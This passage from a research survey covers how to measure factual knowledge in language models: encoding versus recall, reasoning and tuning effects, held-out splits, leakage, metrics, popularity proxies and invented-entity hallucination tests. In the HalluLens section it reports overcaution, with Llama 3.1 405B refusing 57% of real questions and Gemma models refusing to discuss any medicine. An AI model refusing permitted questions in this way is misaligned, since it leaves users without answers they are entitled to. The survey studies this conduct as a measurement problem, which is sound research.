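A small hint can correct many of a model's errors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the improvement did not come merely from starting the answer for the model. But the correct token rules out most wrong answers, so a model could sometimes guess the rest of a name. Sok and colleagues therefore call these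 errors "cue-recoverable" and don't treat the correction alone as proof that the model had stored the fact.

### Encoding against recall

Ranking answers with a probe requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for the commercial models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a test that needs only the answers. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions for each. They separate two properties:

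- A fact is encoded if the model can complete it in something like its original context. The model sees the Wikipedia article up to the point just before the answer, and must either continue the sentence or answer a question about it.
- A fact is known if the model can answer four separate questions about it without that context. Two run in the article's direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

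The model gives eight answers to each question and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two context tests, and as known if it passes all four questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. Smaller models encoded fewer facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

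Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 90.7% of those from the least visited fifth. Among encoded facts, it could recall 77.8% of the popular ones but only 52.9% of the rare ones.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, with or without context. It would pass at least one of two tests for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts, and all four for 0.9⁴ = 66%. These figures resemble the real ones, yet this model has no special problem with recall. The same arithmetic exaggerates the difference between popular and rare facts. "95% encoded, 70% recalled" is therefore a poor measure of how much recall fails, although the example can't account for the whole gap, because passes on the same fact are surely not independent.

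The comparison of question directions is cleaner because it applies the same standard to both. When GPT-5 had to produce the answer, it scored 74% on reverse questions and 83% on direct ones. When it could choose from four options, it scored 91% on reverse questions and 86% on direct ones. A model that had never linked the Boardwalk club to Oasis should struggle with both formats.

If a probe is tested on a held-out category with more rare entities than its training categories, more of the "unknown" facts will be ones that the model has stored but can't recall. A probe that responds to stored facts would then seem to get worse on the new category because the meaning of the label had changed. Comparing the labels with the training text would help, but *LUMOS* (2026) notes that researchers who test models' knowledge rarely do so.

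### Reasoning can turn an unknown fact into a known one

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. In WikiProfile, doing so helped reasoning-trained models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The questions didn't require step-by-step deduction, so it isn't obvious why writing more should help.

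*Thinking to Recall* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the parameters. It measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. This is close to SliCK's standard, which requires only one correct answer. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. A model can therefore recall some facts with reasoning on that look unknown after 100 tries with reasoning off.

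Two mechanisms seem to be involved, and the first is extra computation. The experimenters replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Single-answer accuracy was higher than with reasoning off, by 5.6 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified and 9.7 on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that length mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made results worse.

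The extra correct answers after "Let me think." are the strongest evidence that a model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. Unlike a first token or a Wikipedia passage, the phrase contains no information about the answer, so the information behind those correct answers must already have been in the parameters.

The second mechanism is recalling related facts. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. When the experimenters removed the answer from the list and gave the model the remaining facts, it answered correctly even with reasoning off. Filler text of the same length did not help.

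Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer when the facts it recalls are false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of reasoning traces with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the experimenters compared traces for the same question.

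### Instruction tuning can make a known fact look unknown

Most chatbots are instruction-tuned, meaning developers have trained a base model further to follow requests. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared four base models with their tuned versions. In the main test, the models had to give the areas of 100 places to within 5%. Khalil and Mourad sampled 8 to 12 answers for each of several wordings and took the most frequent one. To rule out the chat format as the cause of any difference, they also gave the tuned models the same kind of unfinished sentence as the base models, such as "The area of X is".

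| Model | Base version, accuracy | Tuned version, unfinished sentence | Questions with any correct sample, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 95% to 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 84% to 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% to 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 90% to 87% |

The two Gemma 3 models lost a lot of accuracy and the other two lost little, so the loss seems to depend on how the developers tuned the model. Khalil and Mourad also ran their full system on six relations, changing only the parameters. The tuned versions scored 0.085 lower for both Gemma 3 models, 0.016 lower for Mistral Nemo and no lower for Gemma 2. The accuracies in the table are somewhat too high, because Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions they used for scoring.

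They conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B forgot facts it had learned, but a dozen samples per wording aren't enough to show this. The model may still store a fact but have become very unlikely to say it. *Inside-Out* found stored facts that did not appear in 1,000 samples.

Labels therefore apply only to one version of a model, used in one way. Gekhman and colleagues labelled facts with a base model, while Yang and colleagues used a tuned one. Tuned models also sometimes decline to answer, and CASAL's rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that often declines can end up with more "unknown" facts than one that knows as much but declines less. Labels from the base version of Gemma 3 27B should not be reused for its tuned version, because for about a quarter of the places in Khalil and Mourad's test, a correct area appeared among the base model's samples but not among the tuned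 model's.

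## Choosing what to hold out and preventing leaks

After labelling each fact known or unknown, the researcher decides which facts to keep out of the fitting data. For the triple (Dan Wickline, place of birth, Norwalk, California), the researcher could hold out one wording of the question, all questions about Wickline, all questions with the answer Norwalk, all birthplaces, all people, or the entire dataset. Each option blocks a different shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without reflecting what the model has stored. No single option blocks them all, so researchers often combine several.

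| Unit held out | Shortcut it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Recognising an exact wording | The same facts may appear in training in other words |
| Subject | Memorising labels for individual names | Common answers; differences between relations |
| Object | Repeating answers from training | Memorised subjects; differences between relations |
| Relation | Memorising how often the model knows facts of that kind | Subjects and kinds of answer that also occur in training |
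| Entity type | Relying on features peculiar to, say, athletes | Wording and kinds of answer that several types share |
| Whole dataset | Relying on one dataset's style, selection and grading | Facts that occur in both datasets |

### New wordings and new names

A model can learn a fact in one wording and fail to produce it in another. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports an extreme case. The experimenters trained one copy of a small model on facts written only as statements, and another copy on facts written in five different forms. They then taught both copies new facts, including capitals, as plain statements. Both copies completed statements about the new capitals almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list-style request, the statement-only copy got 0.2% of the capitals right and the other copy got 97%.

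A test that reused the training wording would have missed this gap. But holding out templates alone can't show that a probe works on other entities, because the new templates can still test facts from the training set.

Holding out subjects tests whether a probe works on names it wasn't trained on. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fits a separate probe for each relation, using 80% of the relation's subjects for training and the other 20% for validation, with no overlap. The probe can't succeed by memorising names, but the same answers can still appear in both sets, so a common answer, such as "Antarctica" in LAMA's continent questions, is still a good guess.

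Some tests need the same answers in the training and held-out sets. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examines whether models can extend a new relation built on one they already know. For instance, the experimenters might train a model to pair Paris with "crab" and hold out Munich. If the model has linked "crab" to being in Europe, it should give "crab" for Munich too. It could not pass this test if the answer "crab" were also held out. Each answer has at least four training subjects and at least one held-out subject, and the test uses a fifth template that is absent from training.

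### From new questions to new relations

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, held out entities, question templates and relations in separate experiments on the same data. Their model received a question and a sentence from Wikipedia, and had to mark the answer in the sentence or indicate that there was none, rather than recall facts from its parameters. Paid annotators wrote 1,192 usable templates for 120 relations, about ten for each.

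The scores below are F1, which here combines precision (the share of returned answers that are right) and recall (the share of answerable questions that get a right answer). One version of the model received the question in words, while another received only a code for the relation, such as R17.

| Held out | Question in words | Relation code only |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Templates | 83.1% | Not applicable |
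| Relations | 39.6% | 4.3% |

With templates from the training set, the model scored 86.6%, so new wordings lowered its score by only 3.5 points. New relations were much harder. The experimenters split the 120 relations in ten different ways, each time using 84 for training, 12 for development and 24 for testing. The best version used three differently worded questions for each fact and scored 41%.

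The relation-code column shows why new entities are a weak test. A code contains no information about what the question means, yet codes worked as well as words when only the entities were new. The two performed differently only when the relations were new.

Even the 41% comes partly from recognizing common kinds of answer, not only from matching each question to the right relation. In a small sample, Levy and colleagues found that the model was right in 73% of cases where it could use a kind of answer common to many relations, such as a date for a "when" question. It was right in only 18% of cases where the kind of answer was specific to one relation, such as "tenor" for a singer's voice type. Holding out "place of death" while training on "place of birth" would still allow this shortcut, because both questions ask for a place.

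### New mixtures of answers

By 2021, some researchers suspected that common answers explained much of the apparent success of models such as BERT on factual-recall tests. These researchers had been tuning prompts to get more facts out of the models, using data with its own mix of common and rare answers.

*P-Adapters* (Newman, Choubey and Rajani, 2021) summarises the critiques. Zhong and colleagues (2021) argued that models pick up which answers are common in the training data instead of learning how to access arbitrary facts. Their work and a related study showed that even simple systems, including language models with random starting weights, could beat always guessing the most common answer. A model with random weights has stored no facts, so its success must come from patterns in the tuning data. Cao and colleagues (2021) found that tuned prompts gave very similar predictions for different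 sets of subjects, and even when the prompt had no subject.

Newman and colleagues tested their method, P-Adapters, with these critiques in mind. A P-Adapter is a small network that changes the numerical form of a prompt before it reaches the main layers of a language model, whose parameters stay fixed. Newman and colleagues trained adapters on all 41 LAMA relations, with separate entity pairs for training and evaluation, and tested them in four settings. The table gives the share of prompts for which BERT-base ranked the right answer first, alone and with one of the adapters.

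| Test setting | BERT alone | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Training templates, similar mixture of answers | 15.7% | 42.5% |
| New templates | 15.7% | 41.5% |
| Training templates with typing errors | 9.2% | 32.6% |
| Each answer equally common within its relation | 6.9% | 19.3% |

The setting with equally common answers was the hardest. Newman and colleagues call it "OOD Objects", although it changes how often each answer occurs, and the answers need not be new.

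BERT alone kept only 44% of its original score in this setting, and the version with the adapter kept 45%. Because the score fell about as much without an adapter, most of the fall could come from BERT's own bias toward common answers, or from the new facts being harder, rather than from the adapter overfitting to common answers. Any hold-out test needs this kind of comparison, because a drop on held-out data doesn't by itself show overfitting.

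The adapter added 12 percentage points when answers were equally common, instead of 27, so the baseline doesn't rule out overfitting either. Newman and colleagues partly disagree with Cao and colleagues' claim that subjects hardly matter. In one version of the adapter, leaving the subject's representation unchanged raised precision by 13%, so the subject does affect which answer ranks first.

New templates were a bigger problem for a system that first classified the relation and then chose a prompt tuned for it. Its classifier's F1 fell from 99% on training templates to 81% on new ones, and the system's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 41.8%. None of the four settings held out a relation, so they can't show whether the adapters would work on kinds of facts absent from training.

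### Relations that are too much alike

A recent study shows how much depends on which relations go on which side. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked models whether an answer had come from a supplied document or from their own knowledge. They then tried to change the reply by shifting the model's internal values along a fixed direction. They fitted the direction on some relations and tested it on others, using two splits for the main results:

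| Relations used for fitting | Relations used for testing |
|---|---|
| Capital, continent, official language, chemical symbol | Author, painter, composer, inventor |
| Capital, official language, author, composer | Continent, chemical symbol, painter, inventor |

The upper split changes both the relations and the entity types, from countries and chemical elements to creative works and inventions. The lower split is easier because a country can appear in a capital question for fitting and a continent question for testing, and because "painter" closely resembles "author" and "composer". Afendulev and colleagues note that how much transfers depends on the split.

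At a sufficient strength, the direction changed between 98.9% and 100% of the replies, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1%. These figures combine both splits, but the direction's rates are so close to 100% that it must have worked on the harder split too. The main results don't include the reverse of the upper split, from works and inventions to countries and elements, so they don't show that transfer works equally well both ways.

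PopQA can cause similar leaks. It has separate questions about the director, screenwriter and producer of films, so one film can appear under three relations. A researcher who holds out "screenwriter" but trains on "director" may put the same obscure film in both the training and test sets. The probe can then predict "unknown" by recognising the film's name from training.

PopQA contains both "capital" and "capital of" as relations. The questions "What is the capital of South Africa?" and "What is Cape Town the capital of?" are about the same fact, with subject and object swapped. A check for repeated subjects would miss this leak, so researchers need to compare the subjects on each side of the split with the objects on the other.

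Holding out a whole dataset avoids some of these decisions but makes a lower score harder to explain. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues train on TriviaQA and test on questions about players, films, cities and songs. The two sets differ in wording, topics and difficulty, and any of these differences could lower the score. Both sets also draw on Wikipedia, and the same fact can appear in both.

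### Guessing from the relation alone

The invented example of capitals and authors has a real counterpart in Yang and colleagues' counts for PopQA. They labelled the questions by the seven-out-of-ten rule, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Relation | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 508 | 112 |
| Place of birth | 33 | 542 |

A probe that detects only the relation predicts "known" for every capital question and "unknown" for every birthplace question. It is right on 508 + 542 = 1,050 of the 1,195 questions, or 88%, and its AUROC is also 0.88.

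These two relations are an extreme pair. Across all 16 relations in PopQA, always choosing the more common label for the relation gives an accuracy of 79%, only slightly better than the 74% from always predicting "unknown". But scoring each question by the share of known facts in its relation gives an AUROC of 0.71. A published AUROC of 0.75 on a random split of these questions would therefore be weak evidence that a probe detects anything about individual facts.

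Holding out relations prevents the probe from memorising their base rates (the share of facts in each that the model knows), but the probe can sometimes still infer them from similar relations. A probe fitted on capitals and birthplaces might learn that the model usually knows facts about places but not facts about people. If the test relations are "country" (499 known, 243 unknown) and "mother" (46 known, 131 unknown), that crude rule would still be right for most of the questions.

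A better score is the AUROC computed within each held-out relation and then averaged over relations, because a probe that responds only to the relation scores 0.5 on it. Researchers can also sample equal numbers of known and unknown facts for each relation, but this discards data. For birthplaces, it would leave 66 of the 575 questions.

Neither remedy removes patterns within a relation. If the model knows the birthplaces of more recent people, for example, a probe might respond to how modern a name sounds.

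### Building a split step by step

Gekhman and colleagues took several of these problems into account when they designed their fine-tuning study. They found that the damage from new facts did reach the held-out relations, a result that a leak between the two groups would have undermined. They started with the 24 relations in EntityQuestions and took these steps:

1. They drew 12 relations at random for training, to avoid cherry-picking.
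2. They reserved the other 12 for the out-of-domain test.
3. They dropped 5 of the reserved relations because they were too similar to training relations, which left 7.
4. They removed questions with more than one correct answer, about 4% of the data.
5. They removed training questions that shared a subject or object with the test set.

One of the five dropped relations was Wikidata's "location". EntityQuestions uses the template "Where is X located?" for both this relation and "located in the administrative territorial entity", which was already in the training set. The two relations have different IDs in Wikidata, but their questions are worded the same way, so holding out "location" would have tested new subjects at most, not a new relation.

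Another was "place of death", because "place of birth" was in the training set. The templates differ ("Where did X die?" and "Where was X born?"), but Gekhman and colleagues thought the answers might require related knowledge. The two facts are often linked, since many people die in the town or country where they were born. Both questions also have a person as the subject and a place as the answer.

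Such decisions require judgement, and another researcher might have dropped more. For example, "Where was X founded?" stayed in the training set and "Who founded X?" stayed in the test set. The answers are of different types, but the subjects are similar, and an article about an organisation often gives both facts in one sentence.

The remaining seven test relations are owner, author, language, manufacturer, creator, performer and founder. None of them has a place as its answer, although more than half of the training questions begin with "Where" or have a country or capital as the answer. The kind of answer therefore differs more between training and test than the test's random starting point might suggest.

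The rule against shared subjects and objects addresses a different leak. In EntityQuestions, for example, the name Bruce Smith appears with two relations, one about his work and one about his birthplace. If one question were in the training set and the other in the test set, the model could learn something about the name during fine-tuning.

The filter probably didn't remove every shared answer, though. It removed only 2.1% of the training data, and 7,890 training questions still ask which country a place is in. The test for the training relations has another 996 such questions. There are so few countries that the two sets almost certainly share many answers. Shared answers are a smaller concern for the seven held-out relations, whose answers are mostly people and companies.

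The random draw also produced groups of similar difficulty. For PaLM 2-S, 33% of the test facts from the 12 training relations were unknown, as were 35% of those from the 7 held-out relations. A large difference would have made the two accuracy scores hard to compare. Within the held-out group, however, the unknown share ranged from 7% for "Which language was X written in?" to 68% for "Who performed X?" A probe tested on all seven together could therefore raise its score by guessing from each relation's share of unknown facts.

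### Scores that follow the share of unknown facts

Some scores can change between domains even when a detector works equally well in both. Yang and colleagues labeled 76% of the TriviaQA questions as known to Llama-3.1-8B, but only 11% of the questions about players, films, cities and songs. A threshold that suits the first mix of known and unknown questions may work poorly for the second.

F1 is especially sensitive to such differences. If a share p of the answers are hallucinations and a detector flags every answer, its precision is p and its recall is 1, so

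F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

With p = 0.93 this useless detector scores 0.96. With p = 0.025 it scores 0.05.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how this affects a transfer test. Cherif ran six hallucination detectors on 600 answers from four small models, 200 in each of three domains, then chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 in each domain and applied them to the other two. The table gives results for the thresholds chosen on the science questions, averaged over the six detectors. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

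| Test domain | Share of answers hallucinated | F1 with science thresholds | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 93% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Search-engine questions | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Commonsense questions | 2.5% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The science thresholds give a high F1 on the search-engine questions and a low F1 on the commonsense ones, but flagging every answer gives almost the same pattern. The detectors' average AUROC on the search-engine questions was 0.545, close to chance, so the F1 of 0.82 is not evidence that the thresholds transfer. Cherif also concludes that class frequency dominates these results.

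The thresholds had F1 scores below 0.96 even on the science questions used to choose them. Flagging everything would have scored 0.96 on those questions, so the search for the best F1 probably skipped the most extreme thresholds.

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions of hallucinated and correct answers, but a reliable estimate still requires enough of both. Only 5 of the 200 commonsense answers were hallucinations, so one detector's AUROC of 0.932 on them depends on how it ranked those five against the rest. Researchers who report F1 should also give the F1 from flagging every answer as a hallucination, and should state whether they chose the threshold before or after seeing the held-out data.

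### Few entity types, large uncertainty

Researchers often have thousands of questions but only a few entity types. Suppose a probe fitted on athletes gets these invented AUROC scores on four held-out types:

| Cities | Films | Songs | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The mean is 0.91. To judge how well it predicts the score on other entity types, the researcher needs the standard error, a measure of how much the mean would vary if the study had drawn a different four types. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.14, so

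standard error = 0.14 / √4 = 0.07.

A 95% confidence interval based on four scores is about 0.91 ± 0.22, which runs from 0.69 to above the maximum score of 1. The formula is crude for so few scores with such an outlier, but it gives a fair idea of how imprecise an estimate from only four types is.

More questions would not help. If the score for each type has a true spread of τ between types and a measurement variance of σ²/n from using n questions, the variance of the mean over k types is

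τ²/k + σ²/(kn).

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays the same. With a million questions of each type, the standard error would still be 0.07 if the four scores didn't change. Halving it would take about 16 types. Researchers who calculate the error from individual questions can get a tiny figure, but it reflects only how precisely they measured these four types.

The mean also hides the most useful result, that the probe did badly on books. The cause might be the entity type, but it could also be a new template, a different kind of answer or more errors in the labels. Rewriting the book questions with a template closer to the athlete one would help separate these causes.

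Repeated splits can make the evidence look larger than it is. Afendulev and colleagues use "painter" and "inventor" as test relations in both of their splits, so the same painting or invention can count twice in the pooled rates. They state that these rates cover pairs of items and splits, not independent facts.

Levy and colleagues had 120 relations, enough to draw 24 for testing in each of ten splits. With only five entity types, as in the invented example, a researcher can fit on each type in turn and test on the other four. This gives 20 scores, but they still cover only five types.

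## Whether a held-out category is really unfamiliar to the model

Holding out all cities keeps them out of the probe's training data, but the language model has still seen cities such as Warsaw in its own training text. To study what a model does when it lacks knowledge, researchers need another way to find unfamiliar entities. They can pick obscure entities by a measure of popularity, invent names, or use a model whose training text they can search. All of these have faults, some of which can make a probe or a refusal method seem to fail on a new category when only the test has changed.

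### Popularity and relation matter more than domain

Yuan and colleagues tested 31 models on FACT-Bench, of which GPT-4 was the strongest, and compared several possible predictors of recall. They measured a fact's popularity by a year of Wikipedia page views for its subject. Half of the questions came from the most popular quarter of facts in each domain and half from the least popular quarter, and accuracy was much higher on the popular half. Accuracy also varied a lot by relation, with models doing well on questions about countries and badly on questions about dates. It varied much less across domains such as finance and travel.

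The design probably reduced the differences between domain scores somewhat. Every domain has the same mix of popular and obscure subjects, with popularity measured relative to the rest of that domain, and each domain's score averages over many relations. In a plain random sample, the model could still score lower on a domain full of obscure entities. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model knows less about a domain just because it was held out.

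The older PopQA results, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, also show strong effects of popularity and relation. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the best GPT-3 model scored 19%. For the "country" relation, accuracy was high and popularity made no visible difference, probably because models can often guess the country from the subject's name.

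The paper projected that models of any practical size would learn few obscure facts, which now looks too pessimistic. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had encoded most facts even from the least visited Wikipedia pages, though it often failed to recall them. Their questions and scoring differ from PopQA's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an entity that could safely be treated as unfamiliar to GPT-3 may be familiar to a current model.

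*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) partly qualifies the FACT-Bench result on domains. After allowing for how prominent an entity is, it still found some kinds of question systematically easier or harder than expected, and questions about when towns were founded were among the harder ones. A town's name turns up in weather reports, sports results and timetables, but its founding date usually appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. The difficulty comes as much from the relation as from the domain, since a question about which country the same town is in might be easy.

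### What page views miss

PopQA uses page views because anyone can look them up for free. Counting an entity's appearances in billions of tokens takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results, and GPT-3's training text was not public.

Page views partly track how expected a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the average log-probability of the name's tokens. Across 22 models, the average rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 means the two measures put the entities in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Log-probability doesn't measure familiarity alone, because a name made of common words can be probable even if nothing has that name.

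A more direct check requires the training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used OLMo, a family of models with fully public training data. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types from Wikidata and counted how often each name and its unambiguous aliases occurred in the 7.4 trillion training tokens. For each type, they kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent entities and compared their counts with page views.

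| Entity type | Rank correlation, all 400 | 200 rarest only | 200 most frequent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Location | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Organisation | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Art | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Product | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The first column looks like strong support for page views, but the sampling accounts for much of it. Suppose page views separated the rare half from the frequent half perfectly, and ordered entities at random within each half. With N entities, the average ranks of the two halves would each lie N/4 from the overall average, so the variance between halves would be N²/16. The total variance of the ranks is about N²/12. The correlation would then be

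(N²/16) / (N²/12) = 0.75,

which is almost exactly the observed average. Page views are good at telling famous entities from very obscure ones. They say almost nothing about which of two obscure people a model has met more often.

Some of the drop among rare entities was to be expected, because a narrow range of counts lowers any correlation. Still, OLMo itself did a little better on rare entities. Mozafari and colleagues asked it which entity in a pair was more popular, and the ranking built from its answers had a correlation of about 0.3 with the counts for the rarest entities.

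The differences between types complicate held-out tests. Suppose a researcher labels entities familiar or unfamiliar by page views, fits a probe on famous and moderately famous places, and tests it on works of art. Among frequent entities, page views track exposure well for places (0.70) but badly for art (0.16). The art labels would contain more errors, so the AUROC could fall even if the probe detected familiarity equally well for both types.

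Other popularity measures don't agree closely either. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with how often names occurred in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found a correlation of only 0.34. Another common measure, the number of Wikipedia languages with an article on the entity, seems to be worse than page views at predicting whether models recognise the entity. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, its correlation with recognition was 0.50. Page views reached 0.77 on the 78 questions that had them, and adding the language count didn't help.

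Even counting an entity's mentions in the training text can give the wrong number. An article about the quarterback Josh Allen might call his team "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", and also use "Buffalo" to mean the city. Searching for "Buffalo Bills" would miss some mentions of the team, while searching for "Buffalo" would include mentions of the city. To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, marked about 400 million mentions in English Wikipedia with the entity each one refers to. They used the pages' own links and software that identifies names and resolves phrases such as "the team". They then trained 12 small models on the marked text so they could trace each mention to the training step where it occurred.

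Their largest models, with 1 billion parameters, reached at most 7.4% on PopQA as a whole but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. OLMo-1B, trained on vastly more text, scored similarly, at 10.4% and 66%. A model therefore needs training text that mentions the subject together with the answer, not just the subject. Page views for the subject can't measure how often the two appear together.

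Popularity also doesn't reliably predict errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides LLaMA-3-8B's hallucinations into those that draw on what the model has associated with the subject and those that don't. Unassociated hallucinations made up 94% of the cases in the least popular group and 34% in the most popular. Associated hallucinations occurred mainly on popular subjects, where a rule based on page views would have predicted a correct answer.

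### Invented names

Fabricated entities avoid the problem of measuring popularity, because there is no true answer for the model to have learned. Bang and colleagues included two sets of them in HalluLens. They made the 8,000 names in the first set by swapping words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checking the results against the source database. One of the made-up animals is "Penapis lusitanica".

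For the second set, language models made up businesses (such as the Storyhouse bookstore), events and product brands. Models often recognise that names they invented don't exist, which might give them an unfair advantage. Bang and colleagues therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, rotating the roles among the three. They then searched the web and kept only the 1,950 names with no match.

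The test prompts the model for information about each entity and counts how often the model answers as if the entity existed. HalluLens has a separate test of real, answerable questions drawn from Wikipedia, which shows how readily each model refuses in general. The models date from 2024.

| Model | Accepted mixed species and drug names | Accepted invented businesses, events and brands | Refused real questions |
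|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 405B has the best score on invented names, but it refused more than half of the real questions. Llama 3.3 70B refused far fewer real questions than Llama 3.1 70B and accepted many more invented names. A low acceptance rate can therefore come from a general reluctance to answer as well as from recognising that a name is unfamiliar. Reluctance doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Mistral 7B refused slightly more real questions than GPT-4o and still accepted far more invented names.

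All 13 models in the study accepted the mixed names more often than the invented businesses, events and brands. One likely reason is that a mixed name has real parts. Both words of a species name may appear in a model's training data, just never together. But the two sets also cover different entity types, so the comparison can't show whether the gap comes from how the names were made or from the kind of thing they name. The Gemma models also refused to discuss any medicine, real or not, so those refusals shouldn't be counted as a sign of unfamiliarity.

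Invented names can also look so odd that a probe separates them from real ones by spelling alone, without detecting whether a name appeared in the model's training text. Srinivas and colleagues tried to prevent this by prompting a language model for replacements with a similar background, so an Australian cyclist got another Australian-sounding name. Their probes still reached an AUROC above 0.9 on the Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters. The weakest results were for people's places of birth and death, where the invented names appeared most often in the training text. Realistic invented names for people are the most likely to belong to a real person. Brzezinka's tests include obscure real entities, which help show whether a signal responds to unfamiliar names in general or only to invented ones.

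### Some relations invite invention

A model's behavior depends on which relation it is asked about, even when all the subjects are fictitious. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SyntHal, a set of 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each. They made the names by combining parts from fixed lists, then asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about them. They counted any specific answer as a hallucination, such as one model's answer that Tedoso Hall is in the "United States".

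Their explanation concerns how models represent relations. Let s be the list of numbers that represents a subject inside the model, and o the list that represents the answer. For some relations, one fixed rule takes every subject close to its answer:

ô = Ws + b,

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both the same for all subjects. Lu and colleagues fitted this rule on three-quarters of a set of real facts for each relation, and tested it on the rest. They scored it by how much closer the prediction came to the direction of the true answer than the subject had been:

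Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)].

The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way. A relation with a high Δcos is nearly linear. In the study, Δcos is 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer. Across the 15 relations, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model, and it was also 0.58 for a model with 123 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can apply a fixed rule to any subject, even an invented one, and produce an answer of the right kind, whereas without such a rule it has no ready answer and is more likely to decline. They stress that this is a correlation and not evidence of the mechanism.

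A rival explanation is that linear relations tend to have fewer possible answers. There are few continents and many chief executives, so a model can guess a continent more easily. Lu and colleagues tested six ways of controlling for the number and spread of answers. Linearity remained a significant predictor in five, but not when they controlled for the effective number of answers, a count that gives little weight to rare ones. With only 15 relations, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart, and both may be partly right. Odd-looking names don't seem to be the cause, since the correlation remained after controlling for how realistic or fictional the names looked.

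Either explanation creates the same practical problem for a held-out test. A researcher who trains a model to decline questions about chief executives and tests it on the countries of landmarks may see more invented answers, even if every subject in both sets is fictitious. As a baseline, the researcher needs to know how often the model invents answers about each relation before this training.

The absolute rates also depend heavily on the prompt. The main test included an instruction to answer with a single short phrase. Without that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B invented only a handful of answers. An instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate reduced the rates for most of the models to zero or nearly zero.

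Lu and colleagues checked their 3,000 prompts against Wikipedia and Wikidata and flagged only five, including "Captain Lake". But the set also includes a question about who Emily Brown's father is. Plenty of real people have that name, so a model has surely seen it. Declining to answer is still right, because the question doesn't refer to any particular Emily Brown. The researchers acknowledge that their check can't prove a name was absent from the training text.

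### A model with a known list of subjects

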